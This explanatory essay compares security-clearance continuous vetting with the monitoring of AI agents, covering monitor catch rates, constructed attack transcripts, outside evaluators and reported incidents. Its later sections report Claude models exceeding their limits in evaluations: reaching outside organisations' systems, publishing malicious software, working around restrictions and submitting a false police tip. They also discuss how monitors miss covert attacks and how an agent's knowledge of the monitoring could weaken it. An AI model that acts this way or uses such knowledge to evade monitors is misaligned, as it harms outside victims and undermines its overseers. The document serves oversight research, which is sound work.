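The Performance Accountability Council, which runs the reform, reported in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* that agencies scheduled 7,716 reinvestigations from January to March 2025 and 100 in the same months of 2026.

The change was more gradual than the figures suggest. Since 2020, agencies with a good enough continuous vetting programme had been free to stop reinvestigating the people enrolled in it. The Performance Accountability Council describes the later requests as unnecessary, so the 99% fall reflects some agencies stopping a practice they could have ended earlier. The fall also covers only new requests, and agencies were still completing thousands of older ones. The council reports that agencies scheduled 73 more in the next quarter and that DCSA withdrew the reinvestigation product, with a few exceptions, at the end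 of June 2026. The remaining reinvestigations are mostly used to resolve serious problems that continuous vetting has found.

DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) confirms for contractors that the government will no longer conduct periodic reinvestigations of people in national security jobs. It is dated 22 April, and DCSA (2026) announced it on 19 May. The 2022 guidance it replaced, which HSToday reproduced, had already ruled them out, so the new document changed less than the announcement suggests. It mainly changed the date from which contractors count the five years until their next questionnaire.

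That questionnaire is a kind of periodic review. Contractors must fill in a new one every five years, whatever their clearance, so people with a Secret clearance now update their details twice as often as under the ten-year cycle. DCSA explains that the automated checks work better with current information. A database search can miss someone who has changed their name or moved abroad, and often only that person can supply the new details.

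### How much earlier problems surface

In its October slides, DCSA (2021) estimated how much time remained until the next reinvestigation when continuous vetting found each problem. The table compares its averages with half the interval between reinvestigations, which is the average wait expected if problems began at random times in the old cycle.

| Clearance | Old interval | Expected wait | DCSA's estimate of time gained |
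|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 10 years | 5 years | 7 years 1 month |
| Top Secret | 5 years | 2 years 6 months | 2 years 7 months |

The Performance Accountability Council gave similar figures in its report for late 2025: seven years for moderate-risk positions and three for high-risk ones.

The Top Secret estimate is almost exactly what the arithmetic predicts. The Secret estimate is two years longer than predicted, which means that the people who caused alerts had typically passed an investigation less than three years before. Many people with a Secret clearance are young service members who leave within a few years, which probably explains much of the difference. If so, the government would never have reinvestigated many of them, and continuous vetting found problems that the old system would have missed.

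In other cases the estimates overstate the gain because they assume that nobody would have noticed the problem before the reinvestigation. In the same slides, 19,000 of the 44,000 valid alerts (43%) gave the agency new information. For the other 57%, the person or somebody else had already reported the event. The 44,000 includes only alerts that passed validation, so it doesn't show how many false matches staff had to discard first.

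By late 2025, continuous vetting was producing about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled, or between four and five a year at that rate. An actionable alert means only that there is new information to review, such as an unpaid debt or a drink-driving arrest. Most people with such a debt or arrest never leak anything, so the number of alerts is a poor measure of how much spying or leaking the programme prevents.

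### Performance that went unmeasured

GAO had made a similar criticism. In 2017 it recommended that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which sets clearance policy, develop measures of how well continuous vetting worked. The office agreed and said it could judge the effects after collecting a year of data. In 2019 the office said an accurate measure would have to wait until the programme was fully in place. By 2021 it had collected figures on alerts, outcomes and staff time but had not analysed them or set targets, and GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring it to act.

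The office had no good reason to wait for full enrolment. By 2019 it had enrolled more than 300,000 people in all seven kinds of check, enough to learn which checks produced useful alerts and which mostly wasted time.

By April 2021, Central Intelligence Agency staff had closed only about 25% of the alerts they had received. Fewer than 1% of alerts from one check of criminal records were relevant to the agency's own personnel. The State Department said it would need more resources to enroll its remaining staff, because each enrolled person already generated so many alerts.

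Reliable measurement is still difficult. The Performance Accountability Council reports that a GAO review in December 2025 found 86% of agencies' data on processing times inaccurate, with a third of the figures wrong by more than 20%. Enrolment figures also need care, because DCSA's director confirmed to GAO in 2025 that the agency was not continuously vetting everyone enrolled from "public trust" jobs, which involve sensitive duties but no classified information.

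### What agencies and contractors report

For GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025), the auditors surveyed 45 agencies, which together employ about 80% of federal staff, and a sample of 626 contractors. All the agencies replied, as did 48% of the contractors. The agencies named timely information about their staff as the main benefit. Forty of them described how the reform had affected their handling of alerts:

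| | Improved | No change | Got worse | No basis to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 27 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Quality of information | 30 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Timeliness | 29 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Ability to reduce risk | 29 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

These favourable results are the opinions of the agencies that run the programme. However, 42 of the 43 agencies to which the question applied found it at least somewhat challenging to adapt their computer systems. One agency spent months preparing for a new case-management system before learning that DCSA had cancelled it. Nearly all the agencies also had difficulty finding enough money and staff.

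Contractors were less enthusiastic about the reform. An estimated 22% said it had improved their ability to manage risk when taking on staff, while 45% saw no change and 8% said their ability had got worse. Many had noticed faster interim clearances, but an estimated 35% had trouble getting information about investigations that followed an alert. Contractors have to decide what work to give an employee under investigation, often without knowing what the alert was about.

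Alerts may be taking longer to resolve. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* shows that DCSA's inventory of alerts needing investigation tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports that the contractor MANTECH complained at a September meeting that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new jobs. Industry representatives at the meeting also asked DCSA how long alerts take to resolve, according to ClearanceJobs. DCSA was still collecting that information, nine years after GAO first asked for performance measures.

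Some agencies publish figures. The Department of Homeland Security told the meeting that it had handled more than 500,000 alerts in the previous quarter, with an average review time of 13 days. It rated 92% of them low-risk and 2%, or about 10,000, high-risk. Review times for the high-risk alerts may have been very different from those for the rest.

### How employers discover fraud

Data on workplace fraud cover people with clean records who misuse their access at work, a type of insider that clearance checks rarely find. In *Occupational Fraud 2024*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners analysed 1,921 cases from 138 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months and cost the employer $145,000.

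Tips exposed 43% of these frauds, about three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Just over half of the tips came from employees, and many of the rest from customers and suppliers. Automated monitoring of transactions found only about one fraud in 20. Tips aren't necessarily more effective, because any employee can report a suspicion, while many organisations have no automated monitoring.

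Frauds that employers found through automated monitoring tended to be shorter and cause smaller losses than those discovered by accident or through the police. Organisations that used proactive data analysis or surprise audits also had median losses and durations about half those of organisations without these controls, or less.

The study includes only frauds that somebody found. Companies that pay for monitoring are also often larger and have other controls, such as hotlines and separate approval of payments, and any of these might explain their lower losses. The study therefore does not show that buying a monitoring program halves a company's losses.

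Monitoring can reduce the median duration of detected frauds without ending any fraud sooner. Suppose a company discovers ten frauds that each lasted 12 months. It then installs a monitor that finds 11 petty frauds, each three months old, that were about to stop unnoticed anyway. The median falls from 12 months to three. A new monitor may also raise the median by uncovering frauds that have gone on for years.

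The fraud data support faster detection as a reasonable aim but do not show how much money it saves. An experiment could settle that by introducing monitoring at randomly chosen branches of a company and comparing their total losses, including those discovered much later, with losses at the other branches.

### Jack Teixeira

Tips help only if people report what they know. Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He had a Top Secret clearance because he worked on a classified network, though he had no need to read the intelligence on it for his job. From 2022 until shortly before his arrest in April 2023, he posted classified information on Discord, a chat platform.

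The Air Force Inspector General's report, released in December 2023, found that members of Jack Teixeira's unit knew of as many as four instances of questionable conduct. In September 2022, a colleague saw him taking notes on classified intelligence, and supervisors told him to stop. In October, they told him to stop looking into intelligence unrelated to his work. In January 2023, someone again saw him viewing material unrelated to his job, but he kept his access throughout this period.

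Most of the people involved knew about only some of these events. According to the Inspector General, a few knew more and deliberately withheld details from security officials because they feared an overreaction. The report concluded that if any of them had come forward, officials would probably have restricted his access and ended the leaks several months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

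The unit's own practices made misuse harder to recognise. Leaders had encouraged support staff to attend intelligence briefings to help them understand why their work mattered, which made it less clear when curiosity became a breach of the rules. Supervision at night was weak and no controls monitored printing, so someone on the night shift could print many classified documents unnoticed.

Some computer monitoring did exist. According to the FBI's affidavit for his arrest, one agency's logs showed that he had opened a particular document the day before a Discord user reposted it. Another agency, which could trace certain searches on classified networks, found that he had searched for "leak" on 6 April, when news of the disclosures was spreading. This evidence helped identify him within days, but only after the leak had become public. In the preceding months, the logs had not prompted anyone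 to ask why a technician was reading so much intelligence.

Continuous vetting would have been little help in catching Teixeira. The Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders by October 2021, presumably including him, but reading documents on a government network does not create a debt or an arrest record. A statistical baseline might also have missed him if he had read intelligence from his first months in the job. A rule that compared the documents he opened with his duties would have had a better chance. In July 2023, the Defense Secretary ordered a new office to oversee the monitoring of users across the department's networks.

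### Objections to monitoring people

Continuous vetting relies on records that may be wrong or belong to someone else. The CIA's irrelevant criminal alerts show how often this can happen, and with millions of people enrolled, even a small error rate affects thousands. The government treats an alert as only a lead, which staff must validate before anyone loses a clearance. To get better data, DCSA is also enrolling contractors in Rap Back, an FBI service that reports new arrests by matching fingerprints, which people share far less often than names.

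Validation protects people from losing a clearance by mistake, but an employee whose alert takes months to resolve may still miss a new job, even if the record turns out to belong to a stranger. Publishing resolution times, as contractors have asked, would at least show how common such waits are. Telling employees about an alert early, except where a warning could help a spy destroy evidence, would let them correct obvious errors.

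Privacy is a harder objection because continuous vetting monitors a person's finances and travel for as long as they hold a clearance, whereas a reinvestigation was intrusive for a few months. Vergun reports that officials were also discussing whether to add social media. The government replies that access to secrets justifies the scrutiny and that clearance holders sign releases, though people whose whole career depends on a clearance can hardly refuse to sign.

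Thieves also target the data. In 2015, hackers stole background investigation records from the federal personnel office. In 2024, GAO found weaknesses in the security and privacy controls of the systems that now hold such records and made 13 recommendations. DCSA had completed 12 of them by May 2025.

A check can apply the same rule to everyone and still flag some groups more often. Police arrest Black Americans at higher rates than white Americans, and people with little family money are more likely to fall behind on debts after an illness or a divorce. The government's guidelines tell adjudicators to consider the whole person and to make allowance for debts caused by events outside the person's control. That should reduce unfair decisions, but a person flagged for such a debt still goes through an investigation that a wealthier colleague avoids. Publishing the rates of alerts and revocations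 by group would show how well adjudicators correct for the difference.

Continuous vetting, like the duty to report treatment, may also discourage people from seeking help. Under the guidelines, counselling alone is no reason to doubt someone's reliability, and none of the seven kinds of automated check covers medical records. DCSA encourages people to report financial and other problems themselves, and an official quoted by Vergun says they will most likely get some assistance. Employees have good reason to believe this only if they see colleagues report problems and keep their clearances.

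### What carries over to agents

Timing matters at least as much for agents. Continuous vetting found problems years sooner because the old reviews were so far apart, and a company that now reviews its agents every quarter could gain weeks or months the same way. That time is easily lost if alerts wait for review. DCSA can receive an alert the day after an arrest, but if the case joins a backlog of 27,000 others, the person may keep their access, or go without a job they deserve, for months. A company should measure the time from an agent's first harmful action to a person's decision about it, and expand monitoring only as fast as its reviewers can handle the alerts.

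The lessons about escalating concerns also apply to AI agents. Teixeira's colleagues each had part of the evidence, as did the OpenAI teams that saw the warning signs in May and June 2026. In both organisations, people treated related events as separate minor problems. If one employee sees the maintenance agent open payroll and another sees it try an old password, neither event may seem worth a formal report. The company needs one place to record both, a low threshold for doing so, and someone who reads all the entries about the same agent. It should also begin with a proportionate response, such as suspending one permission for a day, because people who expect an overreaction may keep quiet.

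An AI agent has no credit or arrest records to monitor. The closest equivalent to a criminal record is the same model's conduct at other companies, but no service like Rap Back reports it. For now, the best evidence about an agent is what it does on the systems it can access. The evidence against Teixeira also came from his activity on systems he could access.

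## How monitoring itself is checked

If a monitor raises no alarms for a month, the agent may have behaved well, or the monitor may have missed everything the agent did wrong. The company cannot tell which from the alerts, because missed cases don't trigger any. Developers therefore create harmful test cases and count how many the monitor catches.

### Tests with constructed transcripts

To test the monitor that watches the maintenance agent, a tester could edit the transcript of an ordinary session so that the agent also copies customer records to an outside address. Only the text changes, so no data moves. The tester prepares 50 such transcripts, each with a different harmful act, and runs the monitor on them with its usual settings. If the monitor flags 40, its catch rate is 80%. The tester also runs it on transcripts of harmless sessions to measure the false alarm rate.

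Testing a monitor on 50 cases gives only a rough estimate of its catch rate. A result of 40 out of 50 is consistent with a true catch rate from 67% to 89%, while 400 out of 500 narrows the range to between 76% and 83%. But the larger test adds little if its 500 transcripts are variations on a handful of ideas, because the monitor will tend to catch or miss all the variations on an idea.

The transcripts also have to resemble what a harmful agent would do. A crude harmful act pasted into an otherwise normal session is easy to spot, so a monitor can score well on such tests and still miss careful misuse. Having an AI model write the transcripts saves time but may make the misuse too easy to detect. METR (2026) gave Anthropic's models 32 ideas for subverting the company's controls, half good and half bad, and asked which were which. The best model got 59% right, which is hardly distinguishable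 from guessing, while a human researcher got about 90% on a sample of 12. The test used the models of March 2026, and later ones may be better judges.

### From coverage to a human decision

A test like this measures one stage of a longer process. Before a monitor can flag a harmful session, the session has to reach it. Afterwards the flag has to survive the filters that discard likely false alarms, and a person has to recognise the problem. Suppose the monitor receives 95% of harmful sessions, flags 80% of those, and the later filters keep 70% of the correct flags. The share of harmful sessions that reaches a person is

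0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 53%.

If the analysts then recognise nine in ten of these as harmful, only 48% lead to any action. The 80% figure is accurate for the monitor, but a developer that published it alone would give a misleading picture of its oversight.

It might also put its effort into the wrong stage. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% would bring the share that reaches a person to 60%, while raising the share of correct flags that survive the filters from 70% to 90% would bring it to 68%. The second change might only require adjusting a threshold, though analysts would then have more false alarms to read.

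A test of the whole monitoring process has to start with a harmless marked action, run from each environment where agents work, to check whether activity there reaches the monitor. The tester then sends the constructed transcripts through the ordinary queue without telling the analysts which cases are tests. Someone who does know stands by to cancel any pause that would interrupt real work. Even this test covers only the environments on the tester's list. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach, and no test of the monitors themselves would have revealed that.

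The people who review monitoring alerts also need testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports on its checks of training environments, the simulated tasks from which its models learn. Automated monitors flagged some environments as flawed, but reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the models trained on those environments for longer than they should have.

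### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80% on constructed attacks, according to Charnock and colleagues. The company also tested its training-time monitoring against known shortcuts, or reward hacks, and the monitoring reliably detected around 90% of them. In an adversarial version of the test, about 40% of the hacks scored too low to count as severe. Anthropic considers that version unrealistic, and the company may be right about today's models, but the difference shows how much a catch rate depends on the difficulty of the test.

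Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated the later stages, in which a program summarises flagged cases and people review them. It also says it occasionally updates its filters without checking how many real cases the new version discards. Outsiders therefore cannot do the multiplication above with Anthropic's own figures.

OpenAI's main published evidence is still that its coding monitor flagged everything employees had reported. A monitor with a poor catch rate could do the same. Suppose there were 100 harmful sessions, 40 blatant and 60 subtle, and employees reported 20 of the blatant ones. If the monitor flagged all 40 blatant sessions and 12 of the subtle ones, it would match every employee report but catch only 52% of the harmful sessions. A perfect match on 20 reports would point to a catch rate of at least 86% if the reports were a random sample of all harmful sessions,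 but in this example they include only blatant sessions, which the monitor catches more often.

### GovAI's five recommendations

Jørgensen and Homewood make much the same criticism in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, published in 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They conclude that neither company has published enough for outsiders to judge how effective its after-the-fact monitoring is overall. As far as they knew, no other developer had published anything on the subject.

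They recommend that developers report four figures and that the tests meet one condition. The right-hand column below shows what a company might report for the maintenance agent.

| Recommendation | Example |
|---|---|
| Report the share of activity monitored, for each type of deployment | 95% of scheduled sessions; 60% of those an engineer starts by hand |
| Report the share of constructed attacks that reaches human review | 28 of 50 |
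| Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | 25 of 28 |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Half within 40 minutes; the slowest took nine hours |
| Make the constructed attacks resemble real ones | Two database administrators wrote them, starting from real sessions |

The first three figures give the result for the whole process, which for scheduled sessions is just under half (95% of 25 out of 50). Separate figures for each deployment type matter because an average can hide the sessions with the least oversight, such as those engineers start by hand.

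Time to detection should be read alongside the catch rate. Undetected attacks have no detection time, so a system that catches only the obvious cases could have an excellent average. Reporting the share of all constructed attacks detected within an hour, a day and a week would be more honest, because missed attacks would then count against the developer.

Realism is the hardest condition for outsiders to check. If a developer publishes its test attacks, they become available to attackers and perhaps to future models that train on the text. If it keeps them secret, readers have to trust its claim that the attacks were difficult. Having an outsider write some of the attacks would help. METR's work at Anthropic gave the company a set of transcripts containing covert attacks, which METR expects will help improve the monitors.

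### What Anthropic found by looking back

Constructed tests can reveal only the failures their designers thought of, but old records may contain others. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company looked for such failures by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach.

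Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and by the next day had identified three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. The models were doing security exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems.

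The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed them, nor had the two victims Anthropic could initially reach. Yet a search found all three incidents within about a day. The evidence had been in the transcripts for up to about three months, and better monitors would have helped only if they had been reading those transcripts. Anthropic admitted in August that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

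The July search also missed a set of transcripts. It relied on AI agents to look through the records, which was quick but incomplete. Staff found the set in August while gathering transcripts for METR to examine. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, which would take one person about 800 years at ten minutes each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but with only four cases, the result is consistent with a catch rate as low as 47%, and Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like when it designed the search.

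The company also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from what they had written. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach was also incomplete, so readers have reason to treat a developer's early explanation of its own incident as provisional.

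Anthropic tested its newer safeguards on real incidents, which make better test cases than constructed ones. Its live monitors, which work as blocking checks, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. Its new after-the-fact monitors caught all the incidents except the one that worried the company most, which they missed because they accepted the model's mistaken account of its situation.

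Anthropic made several changes in August. The live monitor now ends an evaluation and alerts a person if a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. After-the-fact monitoring covers most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models. Outside partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, state which systems are off limits, and monitor the run live.

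### The false police tip

In another, less serious incident on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a site that collects information for the Philadelphia police. Anthropic was testing the model on randomly chosen web pages at the time. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

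The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* reports, citing the police department's statement, that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and notified the police on 7 October. The notice came 81 days after the tip was submitted, and nobody at the company knew about the tip for the first 72. The department called the delay unacceptable.

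The test instructions told the model not to log in or share personal information but did not forbid it to submit forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A monitor that compared each action with those instructions would have found no violation and might have let the tip through. To catch it, the monitor would have needed a more general rule, such as one against sending invented information to a real organisation during a test.

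The tip was one of several cases Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. In another, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after losing the practice copy it was meant to use. Anthropic described most of the cases as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal. It ended the automated process that produced the tip, added a validation step for future tests, and cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations.

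| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | 24 July | Three months for the earliest |
| Similar access by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | Seven months |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | Ten weeks |

These delays are closer to those of a quarterly review than to the 30 minutes OpenAI's coding monitor takes to report. Both companies had working monitors at the time, but the long delays came from activity outside their coverage, which a catch rate does not measure.

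### Two assessments from inside

All the evidence so far comes from developers checking themselves. In 2026, outside evaluators twice worked inside a developer, with access to its staff and internal records. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2026 | July and August 2026 |
| Evaluators | One from METR | Two from METR and one from Redwood Research |
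| Time | Three weeks | Six days |
| Subject | Part of the monitoring and security around internal agents | The agents' behaviour before and during the Hugging Face breach |
| Method | Attacking the safeguards to find weaknesses | Analysing about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages between agents |

Together, the assessments found gaps in what the developers' monitors covered and recorded, and serious weaknesses in how reliably Anthropic's monitors recognised harmful activity.

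David Rein, the METR evaluator at Anthropic, still thought the monitoring was useful. He expected it to catch at least some attacks by a highly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but thought the chance of catching any single attack was much lower. These judgements are consistent because a monitor with a 10% chance of catching each attack has a 90% chance of catching at least one of 22, if its misses are independent. Such a monitor protects much better against an agent that keeps misbehaving than against one that needs to succeed only once.

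Rein also wrote that much of his confidence depended on the agents not knowing how the monitoring worked. That protection could disappear if a later model was trained on the relevant code or given it as part of a task. The findings did not severely undermine the main claims in Anthropic's own risk report, and the company fixed one of the faults in less than a day. They also contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whether developers' internal agents could start running without human knowledge or permission. The work at Anthropic suggested that agents could sometimes have done so on a small scale, but would probably have made a fatal error when trying to keep running.

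*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attempt to understand how the agents behaved. The evaluators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but made further visits to clear up questions about the data and address problems in earlier drafts. They covered 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the warning signs in May and the response after 19 July. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

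OpenAI had the right to remove almost any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues. They state that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. Without that statement, readers could not have known whether the redactions changed the result. The terms still let the company under investigation decide what to remove.

Neither assessment is known to have tested the last stages of the process, in which filters screen flags and people decide what to do. METR's published account of its work at Anthropic doesn't mention these stages, and the work at OpenAI concerned the agents. Anthropic says it has not evaluated these stages extensively itself.

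### The case for a permanent outside presence

Findings like these go out of date as a developer changes its models, tools and monitors, so Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay with the developer. Resident evaluators could examine a new monitor when the developer introduces it and test whether an old fix still works months later. They would also avoid spending the first days of every visit getting laptops and learning how the systems fit together.

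Evaluators already working inside an AI company would help most after an incident. METR needed a new agreement before it could investigate at OpenAI and another before it could investigate at Anthropic. Evaluators already in place would have access, legal terms and some knowledge of the systems on the first day of an investigation.

Evaluators could do some of this work remotely, but the developer would then have to open sensitive systems to the internet or build a copy of them. A copy can leave out the faults that evaluators need to find. Some of what METR found at Anthropic would have been very hard to guess without knowing the company's real infrastructure.

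Other industries already have resident inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at every nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners permanently on site at those with more than $500 billion in assets. American slaughterhouses cannot process animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present.

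These precedents show that companies with valuable secrets can function with inspectors in the building. They are weaker evidence that resident inspectors at an AI developer would catch what visiting ones miss, since Charnock and colleagues cite no comparison of the two. American law also gives the inspectors in these precedents the authority to be there, whereas METR entered Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation. Nuclear inspectors have established standards to apply, while evaluators of AI monitoring are still working out what a good result would be.

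### Cost, secrecy and independence

Few organisations can do this work. Four developers with two resident evaluators each, as a nuclear plant has, would need only eight people, but those people would have to understand security, monitoring and the training of frontier models. Most people who do are already testing models before release or working for a developer, and moving the testers would leave fewer people to run those tests. Computing is expensive too. The AI-assisted analysis at OpenAI cost roughly $400,000, so one investigation of that size every month would cost nearly $5 million a year.

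That sum is small for a frontier developer but large for a nonprofit. But if the developer pays, the evaluators depend on the company they are judging. Charnock and colleagues would rule out both payments tied to the findings and significant commercial relationships between evaluators and developers. A fund that all the developers paid into could reduce this dependence further, provided no company could withdraw its share after a bad report.

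Developers also worry that evaluators could expose their secrets. An evaluator who sits among the staff will overhear conversations about unreleased models, and a court may later order disclosure of the evaluator's notes. A federal court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on its data breach. Company laptops, escorts and a ban on taking copies away would limit the risk, and so would a waiting period before evaluators could join a competitor, like the one-year restriction on some senior bank examiners. With such a restriction, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an ordinary employee who can leave for a rival at any time.

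The legal and reputational risks are harder to remove, because assessments are meant to find embarrassing problems. While assessments remain voluntary, only the developers that accept them expose their faults. That is a good argument for making assessments compulsory, at least for the largest developers.

The most serious objection to resident evaluators is that they may lose their independence. People who share an office for a year become friends, and may come to see the company's compromises as reasonable. Evaluators may also soften a report to protect their access. Rotating them would help, as the nuclear regulator does with its inspectors, but each newcomer has to learn the systems. Having colleagues who have never worked at the developer review the findings would take less effort. The evaluators should also control the text of their reports, though the developer should be able to remove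 security details and trade secrets, but not criticism.

Residents seem worth the expense for the few developers whose systems change every week and whose agents could do great damage. The company with the maintenance agent doesn't need one. It could ask another team, or hire a consultant for a few days a year, to write its 50 test transcripts and follow them from the first log entry to the analyst's decision.

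### Which commitments companies have carried out

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has promised outside evaluators desks, company laptops, ongoing access and permissions similar to those of the company's own risk teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI has promised them access like an employee's. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support without committing their companies to anything specific.

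| Commitment | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: outside review of its cybersecurity incidents | Agreement signed with METR for eight weeks, with an option to extend |
| Anthropic: publish a transcript of the malicious software incident | Done |
| Anthropic: monitor evaluations more closely | In place for high-risk evaluations, by its own account |
| Anthropic: analyse a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests | Planned |
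| Anthropic: permanent outside evaluators | Promised |
| OpenAI: outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Promised; only the six-day investigation completed |

Anthropic had kept its more specific promises, or begun to, within about two months of making them. Its agreement with METR is broader than the terms at OpenAI. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. But the investigation is still about particular incidents and has an end date, which METR can extend only if Anthropic agrees.
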